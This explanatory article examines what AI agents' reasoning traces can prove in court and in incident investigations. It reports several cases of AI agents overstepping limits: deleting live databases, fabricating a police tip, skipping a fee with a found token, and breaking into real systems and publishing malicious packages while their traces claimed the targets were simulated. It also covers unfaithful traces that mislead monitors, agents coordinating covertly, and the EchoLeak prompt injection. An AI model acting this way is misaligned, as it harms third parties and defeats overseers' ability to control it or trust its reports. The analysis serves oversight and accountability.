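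The difficulty of the task explains much of this variation. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Google's small Gemma-2-9B model, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. The kind of error differed between tasks, so they also tried the same kind, a changed number or operation, on hard arithmetic, where it led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

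### Why harder tasks produce more informative traces

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it generates. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them as input for what comes next, like a person doing long multiplication on paper. The text is then part of the computation. On an easy problem, the model can reach the answer without writing out any reasoning, but may do so anyway. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept generating reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

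Similarly, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) thinking of the trace as a scratchpad for planning and memory rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad may show what a model is working towards even if it leaves out many of the influences on the model.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this idea by making their incidental details harder to use. They scattered the links between an airline and its parent company, which had underpaid its staff, through the prompt, so the model had to trace the connection instead of reading it in a single statement. The monitor's success rate rose from 12% to 51%, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 6% to 76%.

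The monitor still missed about half the cases. The stronger models could also handle longer chains without writing anything down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed written steps only when a chain reached 15 links, compared with 6 for the others. As models improve, fewer tasks will require written steps. Jia and Mu also found that a small model trained specifically for reasoning followed planted errors less often than the other models they tested, so their percentages may not apply to commercial agents.

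This makes the most damaging line in the haulier's trace harder to interpret. Any current model can compare nine hours with six without writing anything down, so the written comparison may not have affected the agent's choice. If the agent had to fit 14 deliveries into overlapping time slots, its pages of working would be much more likely to show how it arrived at the schedule.

### Summaries add a second source of error

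A haulier that uses one of the big American providers will usually have, at most, a summary of the agent's reasoning. The raw trace may omit the factor that mattered, and the model that writes the summary may drop factors the trace included. If traces mention a given kind of factor in 60% of the cases where it matters, and summaries keep 70% of those mentions, the summary will include it in only 42% of those cases.

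These percentages are invented, because providers don't publish how often their summaries lose information. The loss could be large. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries and that summarising can introduce artifacts.

A summary can also make the reasoning look tidier than it was. "Considered the cooling limit and selected the cheaper route" might fairly summarise a passage in which the agent noted the limit and went ahead regardless, or one in which it misread the limit as 16 hours. The first passage suggests an accepted risk and the second a mistake, and a reader would need the raw trace to tell which it was.

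Even researchers have trouble separating the two sources of error. Duzan and Cooper Stickland could see only summaries of the Claude models' reasoning, so the summariser, rather than the models, may have caused some of the omissions they measured.

### Changing one factor and running the agent again

Engineers can rerun the delivery order with one fact changed and see whether the agent chooses differently, so they don't have to assume the trace is right about which facts mattered.

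Suppose they rerun the order 200 times without changing anything, and the agent takes the nine-hour route in 37 runs. They then raise the cooling rating from six hours to twelve and rerun the order another 200 times. If the agent now takes the nine-hour route in 160 runs, the rating clearly affects its choice. The agent usually respects the limit, and the spoiled delivery was one of the times it failed to.

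If the agent takes the long route in only 41 runs, the rating seems to make little difference, because the rise of 2 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 4. The comparison of nine with six then probably didn't influence the route, even though it looks like a decision to accept the risk. This would weaken the clinic's claim that the agent weighed the danger and went ahead, but it would also be awkward for the haulier, because it would mean that the agent ignores cooling limits.

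Reruns like these show how an agent tends to behave. They don't establish what caused the outcome of one particular run. For that, Mahale compares the original run with versions in which a single step is different, and separates two effects:

- The total effect is the change in the outcome when the engineers redo a step and let the later steps react to it.
- The direct effect is the change when they redo the step but hold the later steps to what they originally did.

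Subtracting the direct effect from the total gives the part that worked through later steps. In his four-step chain, redoing the retrieval lowers the outcome from 1 to an average of 0.5 if the later steps react, but only to 0.75 if the engineers hold them fixed. Half of the retrieval's effect was therefore direct, and half came from its influence on the final action. Measuring the direct effect also reveals runs in which the direct and indirect effects cancel, making the total misleadingly zero.

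The direct effect has its own weakness, because it can depend on an unlikely scenario. When the retrieval changes in Mahale's chain, the engineers hold the final step to an action that the system would then have taken only one time in ten. Redoing a step that always produces the same result will also show no effect, however important the step was.

Experts can use sound methods and still blame different steps. Mahale compared his total-effect measure with an existing rule that selects the last step with a detectable effect. In all 60 simulated runs, the existing rule selected the final tool call, while his measure selected the retrieval in 52. The results differ because the existing rule finds the point where the outcome became settled, whereas his measure finds the step that changed the outcome. If different companies had supplied the retrieval tool and the booking software, the choice of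 method could decide which one was blamed. An expert should therefore explain what the chosen method identifies.

### Randomness and changed models

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the same order can produce different routes. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model pick the likeliest token each time, does not fully remove this variation. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which 1,000 responses to the same prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, though all began with the same 102 tokens. The responses differed because servers group requests differently as demand changes, which slightly alters the arithmetic. With software that corrected for this, all 1,000 responses matched, but a different graphics chip or software version can bring the differences back.

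The engineers therefore need to rerun the unchanged order several times before they alter anything. If the routes already differ between those reruns, the engineers can't attribute a difference of the same size to the cooling rating.

The engineers also need to recreate the conditions of the original run. If the agent looks up today's traffic instead of the traffic on the day of the delivery, the rerun changes more than one factor. They should therefore give it the recorded tool results, and they must stop it from booking a real lorry. A haulier can do much of this work with a full agent log and no reasoning trace, but not with the reasoning trace alone.

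Changes to the model are harder to deal with. If the provider has retired or updated it, a rerun is evidence about the replacement, which may follow limits that the original did not. The model's name may not be enough to identify the version. Young, for example, was uncertain which version of DeepSeek-R1 he had tested. A haulier that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep an exact copy, but one that rents a model has to ask the provider to keep the old version available, preferably before the accident investigation ends.

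### What a reader can infer from a trace

If the record is intact, the clinic can use the raw trace to show that the model generated certain text at a certain point in the run, even if the trace is not faithful. The passage about nine and six hours shows that the haulier's system had both figures, side by side, before the lorry left. The clinic can therefore argue that the haulier should have had a check that caught the conflict, whether or not the comparison affected the agent's choice.

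The claim that the agent took the route because it had decided to accept the risk needs more support. It would be stronger if the trace contained a specific plan that the agent then carried out, if the task was hard enough to require written steps, or if reruns showed that the agent responds to the factors it wrote about. Without reruns, a general reason given for an easy choice is weak evidence of what caused that choice.

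A trace's failure to mention a factor is even weaker evidence of why the agent acted. Suppose a recruitment agent has given a candidate a low rating, and there is an even chance that an irrelevant detail in her application affected it. In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's hiring test, the monitor found such influences 46% of the time. At that rate, if traces never mention a detail that had no effect, a trace that omits the detail lowers the probability from 50% to 35%. When the developer had told the model to focus on substance, the monitor's success rate fell to 9%, and the same omission would lower the probability only to 48%. In the software task, where the monitor found 93% of the influences, it would lower the probability to about 7%. An employer that offers such a trace as proof of a fair decision has therefore proved very little, unless it can show that its agent's traces usually mention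 such influences.

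## What could a trace prove in court?

Weak evidence can still be admissible. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 401, the clinic only has to show that the trace makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The other evidence rules are harder to satisfy, and whether the trace satisfies them depends largely on what the clinic wants it to prove. A judge might let jurors treat the comparison of nine hours with six as proof that the haulier's system held both figures, but not as proof that anyone at the haulier knew of the danger.

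### Showing that the trace is genuine

The clinic must first authenticate the trace, which means offering enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the clinic says it is. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this by describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify this in writing instead of testifying, but a witness may still have to explain the record, according to commentary published by the Colorado Judicial Branch.

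"Accurate" can mean several things when applied to a reasoning trace. An engineer at the provider can certify that the server stored the text exactly as the model generated it, but not that the journey took nine hours or that the comparison affected the route. Authentication should require only the first, but judges sometimes ask for more. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal opinions from 2020 to 2026 and finds several that confuse authenticity with reliability. In one, a Mississippi judge held that data on a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that produced it.

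The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases. Testimony from a witness who knows the system is a common alternative. The clinic may not need even such a witness for the haulier's own log, since judges commonly accept a party's production of a document from its files as evidence that the document is genuine. As of late August 2026, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first order that directly tests the authentication of an agent log.

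A party may also allege that a trace is forged, since anyone can ask a chatbot to write a plausible one. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has a working draft, Rule 901(c), for evidence that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would have to produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the committee is holding the draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen had dealt with deepfakes.

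### Why the trace is probably not hearsay

Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers as proof of what the statement asserts. Rule 801, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, defines a statement as "a person's" assertion, which leaves out text that a model generates. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with illegally re-entering the country disputed which side of the Mexican border he was on when agents arrested him. The Ninth Circuit held that a marker on a Google Earth image was not hearsay because the program had placed it from GPS coordinates, though a marker that a person had placed and labelled by hand would have been hearsay.

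A trace can still contain hearsay if it repeats what people have said. Suppose the six-hour limit came from an email from the cooling unit's supplier. The clinic could not use the trace to prove that the cooling fails after six hours unless the email satisfied the hearsay rule. But it could use the trace to show that the haulier's system had the figure, because that does not depend on whether the supplier was right.

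Parties usually get company documents past the hearsay rule through the business records exception, Rule 803(6). It covers records that a business regularly makes, at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by "a person with knowledge". A dispatcher's typed approval fits the exception, but the model's reasoning fits badly because no person supplied it. The reasoning doesn't need an exception, however, if it isn't hearsay.

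The definition leaves a gap for explanations an agent gives after the event. Suppose the haulier's manager testifies that, the morning after the accident, the agent told him a road closure had left it no choice. The hearsay rule would normally exclude this testimony if a driver had told him that, but no rule so clearly excludes it when an agent did, even though models' later explanations can have little to do with what caused their choices.

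Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) describes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to close this gap by extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts would then use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. The clinic could probably still use the original trace, since it would be offering the comparison to show what figures the system held, but the manager would have a harder time. But Furman reports that the committee thinks hearsay law is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. That objection isn't decisive, because the exceptions already let courts admit many statements whose authors never testify.

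### Unfair prejudice and expert explanation

Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. The word "substantially" favours admission. But reasoning traces are often in the first person, and a line such as "the cooling is rated for six hours, but I'll take the cheaper route" sounds like a confession. The judge can tell jurors that software generated the text and that the text may not show what produced the choice, though nobody knows how well jurors would follow that instruction.

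Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and apply reliable methods reliably. Jurors can see without an expert that nine is more than six, but they need one if the clinic claims that the agent weighed the limit and overrode it. The expert would have to support that claim with something like controlled reruns. An expert who has only read the trace should not be allowed to testify that the agent "accepted the risk", because jurors can read the trace too and reading is not a tested method for finding causes.

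### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by having a technician who doesn't understand the software bring a printout of its conclusion to court. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to stop this. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. The draft applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if it would count as expert testimony coming from a witness.

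The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. On 7 May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require both advance notice and an expert. In exceptional circumstances, other proof such as validation tests might be enough without an expert. The committee decided to consult technical experts before sending the new version out for comment.

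That consultation was due at the committee's autumn meeting, which PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* lists for 15 October. It was to include a symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee does not appear to have published another version since, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect before December 2029, according to the *Texas Law Review* essay.

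Rule 707 would probably not cover the sentence about nine hours and six, because a dispatcher could have testified to both figures without being an expert. It would apply if the trace also included an estimate that the medicines had an 80% chance of surviving and the haulier offered that estimate to show that the risk was reasonable. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The haulier would therefore struggle to get the estimate admitted if its provider had deleted the working behind it.

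### Four things a trace might prove

| What a party wants to prove | Strongest evidence | What the trace adds |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Tool calls and their results | Little, since a model can write about actions it never takes |
| What information the system held | Retrieved data and the raw trace | That the agent had put the two figures together |
| That the design was defective | Reruns, records of many runs, expert testimony | One example of the fault |
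| What a person or company knew | Emails, alerts, records of who read what | Little, unless someone read it |

In many American states, a claimant who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The obvious alternative here is a check that blocks a booking when the route is too long for the cooling rating. The trace helps the clinic because it shows that the agent already had all the information the check would need, but it does not show that the check would work without blocking safe deliveries.

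### Who knew about the danger?

"The agent noticed the risk" is a description of text that software generated. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not an employee. Some courts also add together what different employees know, an approach that an appeals court approved in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. But the court was still combining what people knew. If the haulier's fleet engineer knew the cooling lasted six hours and no employee knew that the new route took nine, the employees' combined knowledge did not include the conflict.

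In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered how to establish knowledge when software makes the decisions. A fault on a cryptocurrency platform had led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price, and the platform argued that the trader who profited must have known the trades were a mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the trader's software. A court taking that approach would ask what the haulier's staff expected when they set up the agent. However, the trading software was deterministic and its programmer had chosen the fallback price himself, whereas nobody at the haulier wrote a rule telling the agent to ignore the cooling limit.

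The clinic may not need to prove knowledge, because in a negligence case it is enough that a careful haulier would have discovered the conflict or had a check that caught it. A court may not need to know much about the machine's reasoning either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and did not have to show why the chatbot gave it. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him about C$812 including interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts, but it is a sensible response to any haulier that tries to blame its agent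 as a separate party.

In *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton*, by contrast, a Delaware court effectively treated AI chats as evidence of a company's strategy and bad faith. Krafton, a video game company, had bought a studio and promised the sellers a further payment if the studio met certain targets. Blakes' *Prompts and Production* (2026) reports that Krafton's chief executive used AI to plan how to take control of the studio and avoid the payment, then carried out the plan. The chats were good evidence of the company's intent because a person with authority over it had written the prompts, read the replies and acted on them, whereas nobody with such authority wrote the prompts for the delivery trace, read it or acted on it.

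The English case *Cork v. Smith*, described by Blakes, is closer to what might happen if a dispatcher approves the agent's routes. A lawyer relied on a statutory provision that a chatbot had misquoted, although the chatbot had warned the lawyer to "verify the wording". The court treated the ignored warning as evidence of a lack of care. If the haulier's software had displayed "route nine hours, cooling six" above the approval button, the clinic could make the same argument against the dispatcher. The clinic should therefore ask for a record of what was on the dispatcher's screen, which may be more useful than the raw trace.

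Human knowledge matters most if the clinic wants punitive damages. In California, for example, a claimant generally has to show that an officer, director or managing agent of the company took part in, authorised or ratified the misconduct. The claimant can't show that with a passage of reasoning that no one opened.

### Can the record answer the question?

Janssen's *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) proposes a test of "evidentiary adequacy" for the records of AI agents. Under this test, a record can be used to answer a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure can recover the true answer from its contents. The record therefore needs to include labels that connect events to the relevant legal categories and show the relationship between the events on which the answer depends.

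Suppose the question is whether the haulier sent refrigerated medicines on a journey longer than the six hours the lorry's cooling was rated for. A log entry reads "order 5512, nine hours". It doesn't show that the goods were medicines or that the lorry carrying them had a six-hour rating. The entry would be identical if order 5512 had been a crate of tiles, so even an expert couldn't tell from it alone whether the haulier broke the limit.

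The same problem arises when a company says that a human was in control. A log may show that a dispatcher clicked "approve" at 14:05, but not whether she had the authority to cancel the delivery or enough time to do so. ComplexDiscovery gives a similar example, a log that records who approved something but not how long that person looked at it. Making a log impossible to alter proves only that nobody has changed the recorded facts, and doesn't add the missing ones.

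Reasoning text can sometimes supply a missing connection. For instance, the agent may have written that order 5512 was insulin and that lorry 7 would carry it. But the model's account may be wrong, so the clinic should check it against the order and the vehicle records.

Janssen presents the test as necessary but not sufficient, since a record can contain everything required and still be false. He also excludes questions about an agent's general behaviour, such as whether it is fair or robust, which leaves out much of what the clinic would need to prove a defect. He plans to compare how well expert panels answer questions from bare logs and from fuller records, but has not reported results. The test is also stricter than a trial, where jurors can combine an incomplete log with a driver's testimony and a delivery note, and in a civil case need only find a fact more likely than not. The test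 is therefore more useful to an engineer deciding what a log should contain than to a judge deciding whether to admit one.

### What a missing entry proves

The haulier may argue that the agent never received a temperature warning, since its log contains none. Rule 803(7) allows a party to use the absence of a business record in this way only if the business regularly recorded that kind of event and the circumstances do not suggest that the record is untrustworthy. vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. If the company records every rental and its computer shows none for that car, the driver probably wasn't a customer.

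The same reasoning applies to machine logs, whether or not they count as hearsay. If the haulier's software records every warning, the missing entry is strong evidence that there was no warning. But some systems record only one request in 100 to save money. The log would then omit a real warning 99 times out of 100, so the missing entry would prove almost nothing. The clinic should ask for the logging settings in force on the day of the delivery, and its expert could trigger a warning under those settings to see whether an entry appears.

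The clinic has to meet the same standard. If dispatchers sometimes approved routes by phone, the lack of an approval in the log doesn't prove that nobody approved the route. A factor's absence from the reasoning text also doesn't prove that the factor had no influence, because models often omit what influenced them.

### The sentence about cooling time

The clinic's best argument is that jurors need only believe that the haulier's system had compared the two figures before the lorry left, not anything about the agent's mind. Without the sentence in the trace, the haulier could suggest that the figures were in separate files and would have been hard to connect.

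The haulier's best argument is that the sentence adds little to the log and could do a lot of unfair damage. The haulier could offer to admit that its system held both figures and had compared them, then ask the judge to exclude the wording. *Old Chief v. United States* (1997) gives this some support. A man charged with possessing a gun as a convicted felon offered to admit that he had a conviction, so that jurors would not learn what it was for. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have accepted, because the details added nothing the prosecution needed and could lead jurors to convict him for his past. The haulier could argue that no one at the company read the sentence and that jurors would punish the company as if someone there had confessed.

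The clinic can reply that *Old Chief* also says a party may normally choose how to prove its case, and that the exception concerned a defendant's legal status, not the events in dispute. This seems the better reading, because the sentence is part of the story of how the medicines spoiled, and an agreed statement that "the system had compared the figures" would be vaguer than the text itself.

A judge would therefore probably admit the sentence in a negligence case and instruct jurors that they may use it to decide what information the system held and whether the haulier should have had a check. The haulier could also insist, under Rule 106, that jurors see any nearby passage that fairness requires, such as the agent's note that the night would be cold. The judge should not let the clinic's lawyer tell the jury that the haulier "knew" unless the clinic had evidence that a person saw the comparison.

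## How much do traces help investigators after an incident?

An accident investigator wants to know why the medicines spoiled so that the next load doesn't. She does not have to prove that anyone is liable, so she can follow up a passage that a judge might keep from a jury. A reasoning trace can help her more than it helps the clinic's lawyer, because a lead is worth having even if it turns out to be wrong. In the agent incidents that companies and users have described publicly, however, the instructions and the record of actions explain most of what is known, and in the best-documented case, the first people who read the trace were misled by it.

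### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrow from the methods aviation investigators use for human error. These methods work back from the last mistake to the conditions and management decisions behind it. They divide the causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors are part of the agent, such as its training, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors come from the job, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or misleading information. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice an input, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The paper uses "cognitive" only to classify behaviour and does not assume an agent has a mind.

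The table applies the framework to the spoiled delivery.

| Kind of cause | What might have gone wrong | Records that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | The system prompt stressed cost and never mentioned cooling | System prompt, scaffolding logs, history of changes |
| Contextual factor | A mapping tool gave the wrong journey time | Instructions, retrieved data, tool versions and errors |
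| Cognitive error | The agent misread the six-hour limit, or went ahead despite it | Reasoning trace, actions, outputs |

Most records help investigators identify only one of the three kinds of cause. The reasoning trace can help with all three, as can the record of the agent's actions and details such as timestamps. For example, a trace that includes "the instructions put cost first" gives an investigator a reason to look at the system prompt.

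The paper's best illustration is EchoLeak, a flaw researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack, but they don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognized it as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures may need different fixes, but the action log would look the same for both. A trace might distinguish them, but not if it never mentioned the hidden text.

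### What companies should keep and share

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and keep them longer if an incident needs more investigation. They suggest a longer initial period for agents that do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or buying things through a user's account. An agent that dispatches refrigerated medicines seems to belong in that group. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that zero data retention may make a full investigation impossible.

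Under their proposal, the initial incident report would contain less than the company's own files. It would include redacted logs, the exact model version and the settings needed to rerun it. Investigators could then ask for the fuller logs. After a serious incident, they might also work on the company's premises or use a special connection to the versions of the model and its scaffolding that were running at the time.

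Even a complete agent log may not give investigators enough information. An agent that uses a web browser might save screenshots of each page but no record that its user had agreed to a data policy in an earlier session. The paper therefore recommends that companies record the state of a tool, such as the contents of a shopping basket, before and after the agent uses it.

Laws such as the AI Act will require providers to investigate some serious incidents, but otherwise most of this depends on companies' goodwill. Ezell and colleagues point out that no secure system exists for passing sensitive logs between organisations, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them. Companies also don't know how far their own incident records will expose them to liability, which gives them a reason to record less.

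### Records that disappear or are split up

More recent work emphasises what the model was reading more than the trace. Pustozerova and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts on attacks against agents, want companies to save the reasoning text but consider the model's input "even more relevant". An attacker's instruction may be in that input only briefly. Suppose someone alters a supplier's web page to say that the cooling unit lasts twelve hours, then changes it back after the lorry leaves. The agent's trace might repeat the figure without its source, and an investigator who checked the page would find the correct figure.

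The experts propose storing the full input in a form that nobody can alter, along with every change to the agent's memory. That would create a large collection of private data, and the paper does not resolve how to balance its value to investigators against the cost and the privacy risk. According to the paper, an attacker can also corrupt an agent gradually, so logs kept for only the AI Act's minimum of six months may be gone before anyone notices.

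Records are harder to piece together when several agents share a job. One agent might plan the haulier's routes while a second checks the vehicles and a third books them. Each could work as intended and the medicines could still spoil because the second agent's warning never reached the third. An investigator would need the messages between the agents, but their timestamps may give the wrong order if the servers' clocks aren't synchronized. She would also need to know whose permissions each agent was using, since one agent may act for another that is acting for a person.

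METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a real incident in which several OpenAI agents spent days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate the attack. Someone who read only one agent's trace could easily have missed how the others contributed.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds no standard requirements for what companies should monitor and report, which makes incidents at different companies hard to compare. AI also lacks the widely used systems for collecting reports of near misses that some other high-risk industries have. Automated monitoring misses many incidents too. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.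 If an investigation starts only when an injured person complains, investigators can use the trace only if it has been kept until then.

### The false homicide tip

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. The best known involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m., it filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about an unsolved killing, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene.

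Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The web page contained no description of a suspect, so the model made up the sighting. An investigator could establish both the gap in the instructions and the fabrication from the instructions, the page and the text of the tip, without any reasoning trace. In the framework's terms, the gap is a contextual factor.

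It is less clear why the model wrote a false statement instead of leaving the form alone. Anthropic thinks the model was "producing example content for the task" and not trying to mislead anyone, but adds that this view may change. Bot Mutiny quotes no reasoning from the model, so it doesn't show whether the trace supports Anthropic's explanation.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its own test logs. The police had also received the tip, but their system had marked it as spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account, and they called the delay "unacceptable". If a customer's agent had sent the tip and the provider had deleted the records after 30 days, the records would have been gone for six weeks by the time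 anyone looked.

Reasoning text might add more in some of the report's other cases. Claude Mythos 5, for example, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. The action log can show how the model got around the payment, but not whether it had recognised that a fee was due. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning the model works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company withheld some details to protect the organisations' systems and at their request, which makes that diagnosis harder for outsiders to check.

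### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who had told it not to make changes. He found out quickly because he was working with the agent himself, and he published parts of their exchanges. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he did. The exchanges are good evidence of his instructions and of what the agent told him, but poor evidence of why it deleted the database, because it wrote the explanation about panicking afterwards.

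In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed the live database and servers of DataTalks.Club, a site that offers free courses on working with data. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the site, published an account soon afterwards. He had asked the agent to remove duplicate resources with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. The agent was using an old file that also listed the live site. By his account, it told him beforehand that deleting everything through Terraform would be cleaner, and he let it continue because that sounded logical. He noticed the problem soon after the command ran.

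That explanation shows the plan Grigorev accepted, which the action log doesn't. But a reader would also need the old file to see the mistake. No public record appears to show what raw reasoning survived from either incident, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have revealed more.

In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) uses both incidents to argue that companies confuse having records with having answers. In each case, the deletion is well documented, but no single record shows what rule or permission authorised it. He proposes separate checks of whether the evidence establishes who was acting, on whose authority, under which policy and on what basis. His method classes reasoning traces as "opaque". That seems right for the question of authority, because an agent can write that it has permission when it has none.

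He has tested the method only on 140 invented scenarios and three public incidents, and he says the results show how his software behaves but do not validate the method. An investigator can still use the basic point. After the spoiled delivery, she should first check the haulier's settings and contracts to find out who had allowed the agent to change routes without approval, and then read the trace.

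### A trace that misled its first readers

Four security incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are a better test of the value of traces, because the company explained what the reasoning contained and why it had changed its interpretation. All four occurred during exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and they broke into real systems.

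In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models' reasoning regularly included descriptions of the internet as a simulation, so it looked as though they had attacked real targets by mistake. In September, the company said it had been wrong to infer the models' beliefs so confidently from their words alone.

The most serious run involved Claude Mythos 5 and lasted almost 1,900 actions. The model published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout the run, the model generally wrote in its trace that none of this was real.

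Anthropic tested that claim in two ways:

- Staff showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the trace from the incident had clearly said so for only about 1% of actions.
- They reran the model from just before it committed to the attack, after adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of them.

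The model's stated belief therefore had little effect on its actions. Only an explicit message that a server was live on the public internet reliably stopped the model from uploading the package by the original route. In 22% of the reruns with that message, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

This matters in court because the trace favoured the company. A defence lawyer could have quoted it as evidence of an honest mistake, and a claimant who received only the text would have struggled to rebut it. Anthropic found that its new automated system for reading traces would have missed the incident, because the model's reasoning led the system to classify the environment as simulated.

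The traces were more helpful in the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, which downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the exercise covered it, because the company's name matched the fictional target's. Nobody could have learned that from the actions alone. In reruns, the model attacked much less often after staff added clues that the attack was unauthorised, which supported this explanation. Despite the misreading in July, Anthropic trusts reasoning text and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

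The company had stored the transcripts but was still slow to find one of the incidents, which dated from January 2026. A search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting material for METR. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also had the models and tools for studying their internal activity, which a haulier's investigator would lack. It agreed to give METR transcripts and let its employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the extent of that access. Outsiders can investigate on these terms only if a company invites them, but they are in a stronger position when they run the system themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute,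 a government body, was testing Mythos 5 when, in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute published its own report in August, more than two months before Anthropic's assessment.

### Cockpit recordings

American aviation law gives the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, full access to sensitive cockpit voice recordings while limiting what everyone else can do with them. Under 49 U.S.C. 1114(c), the Board may not release the audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident.

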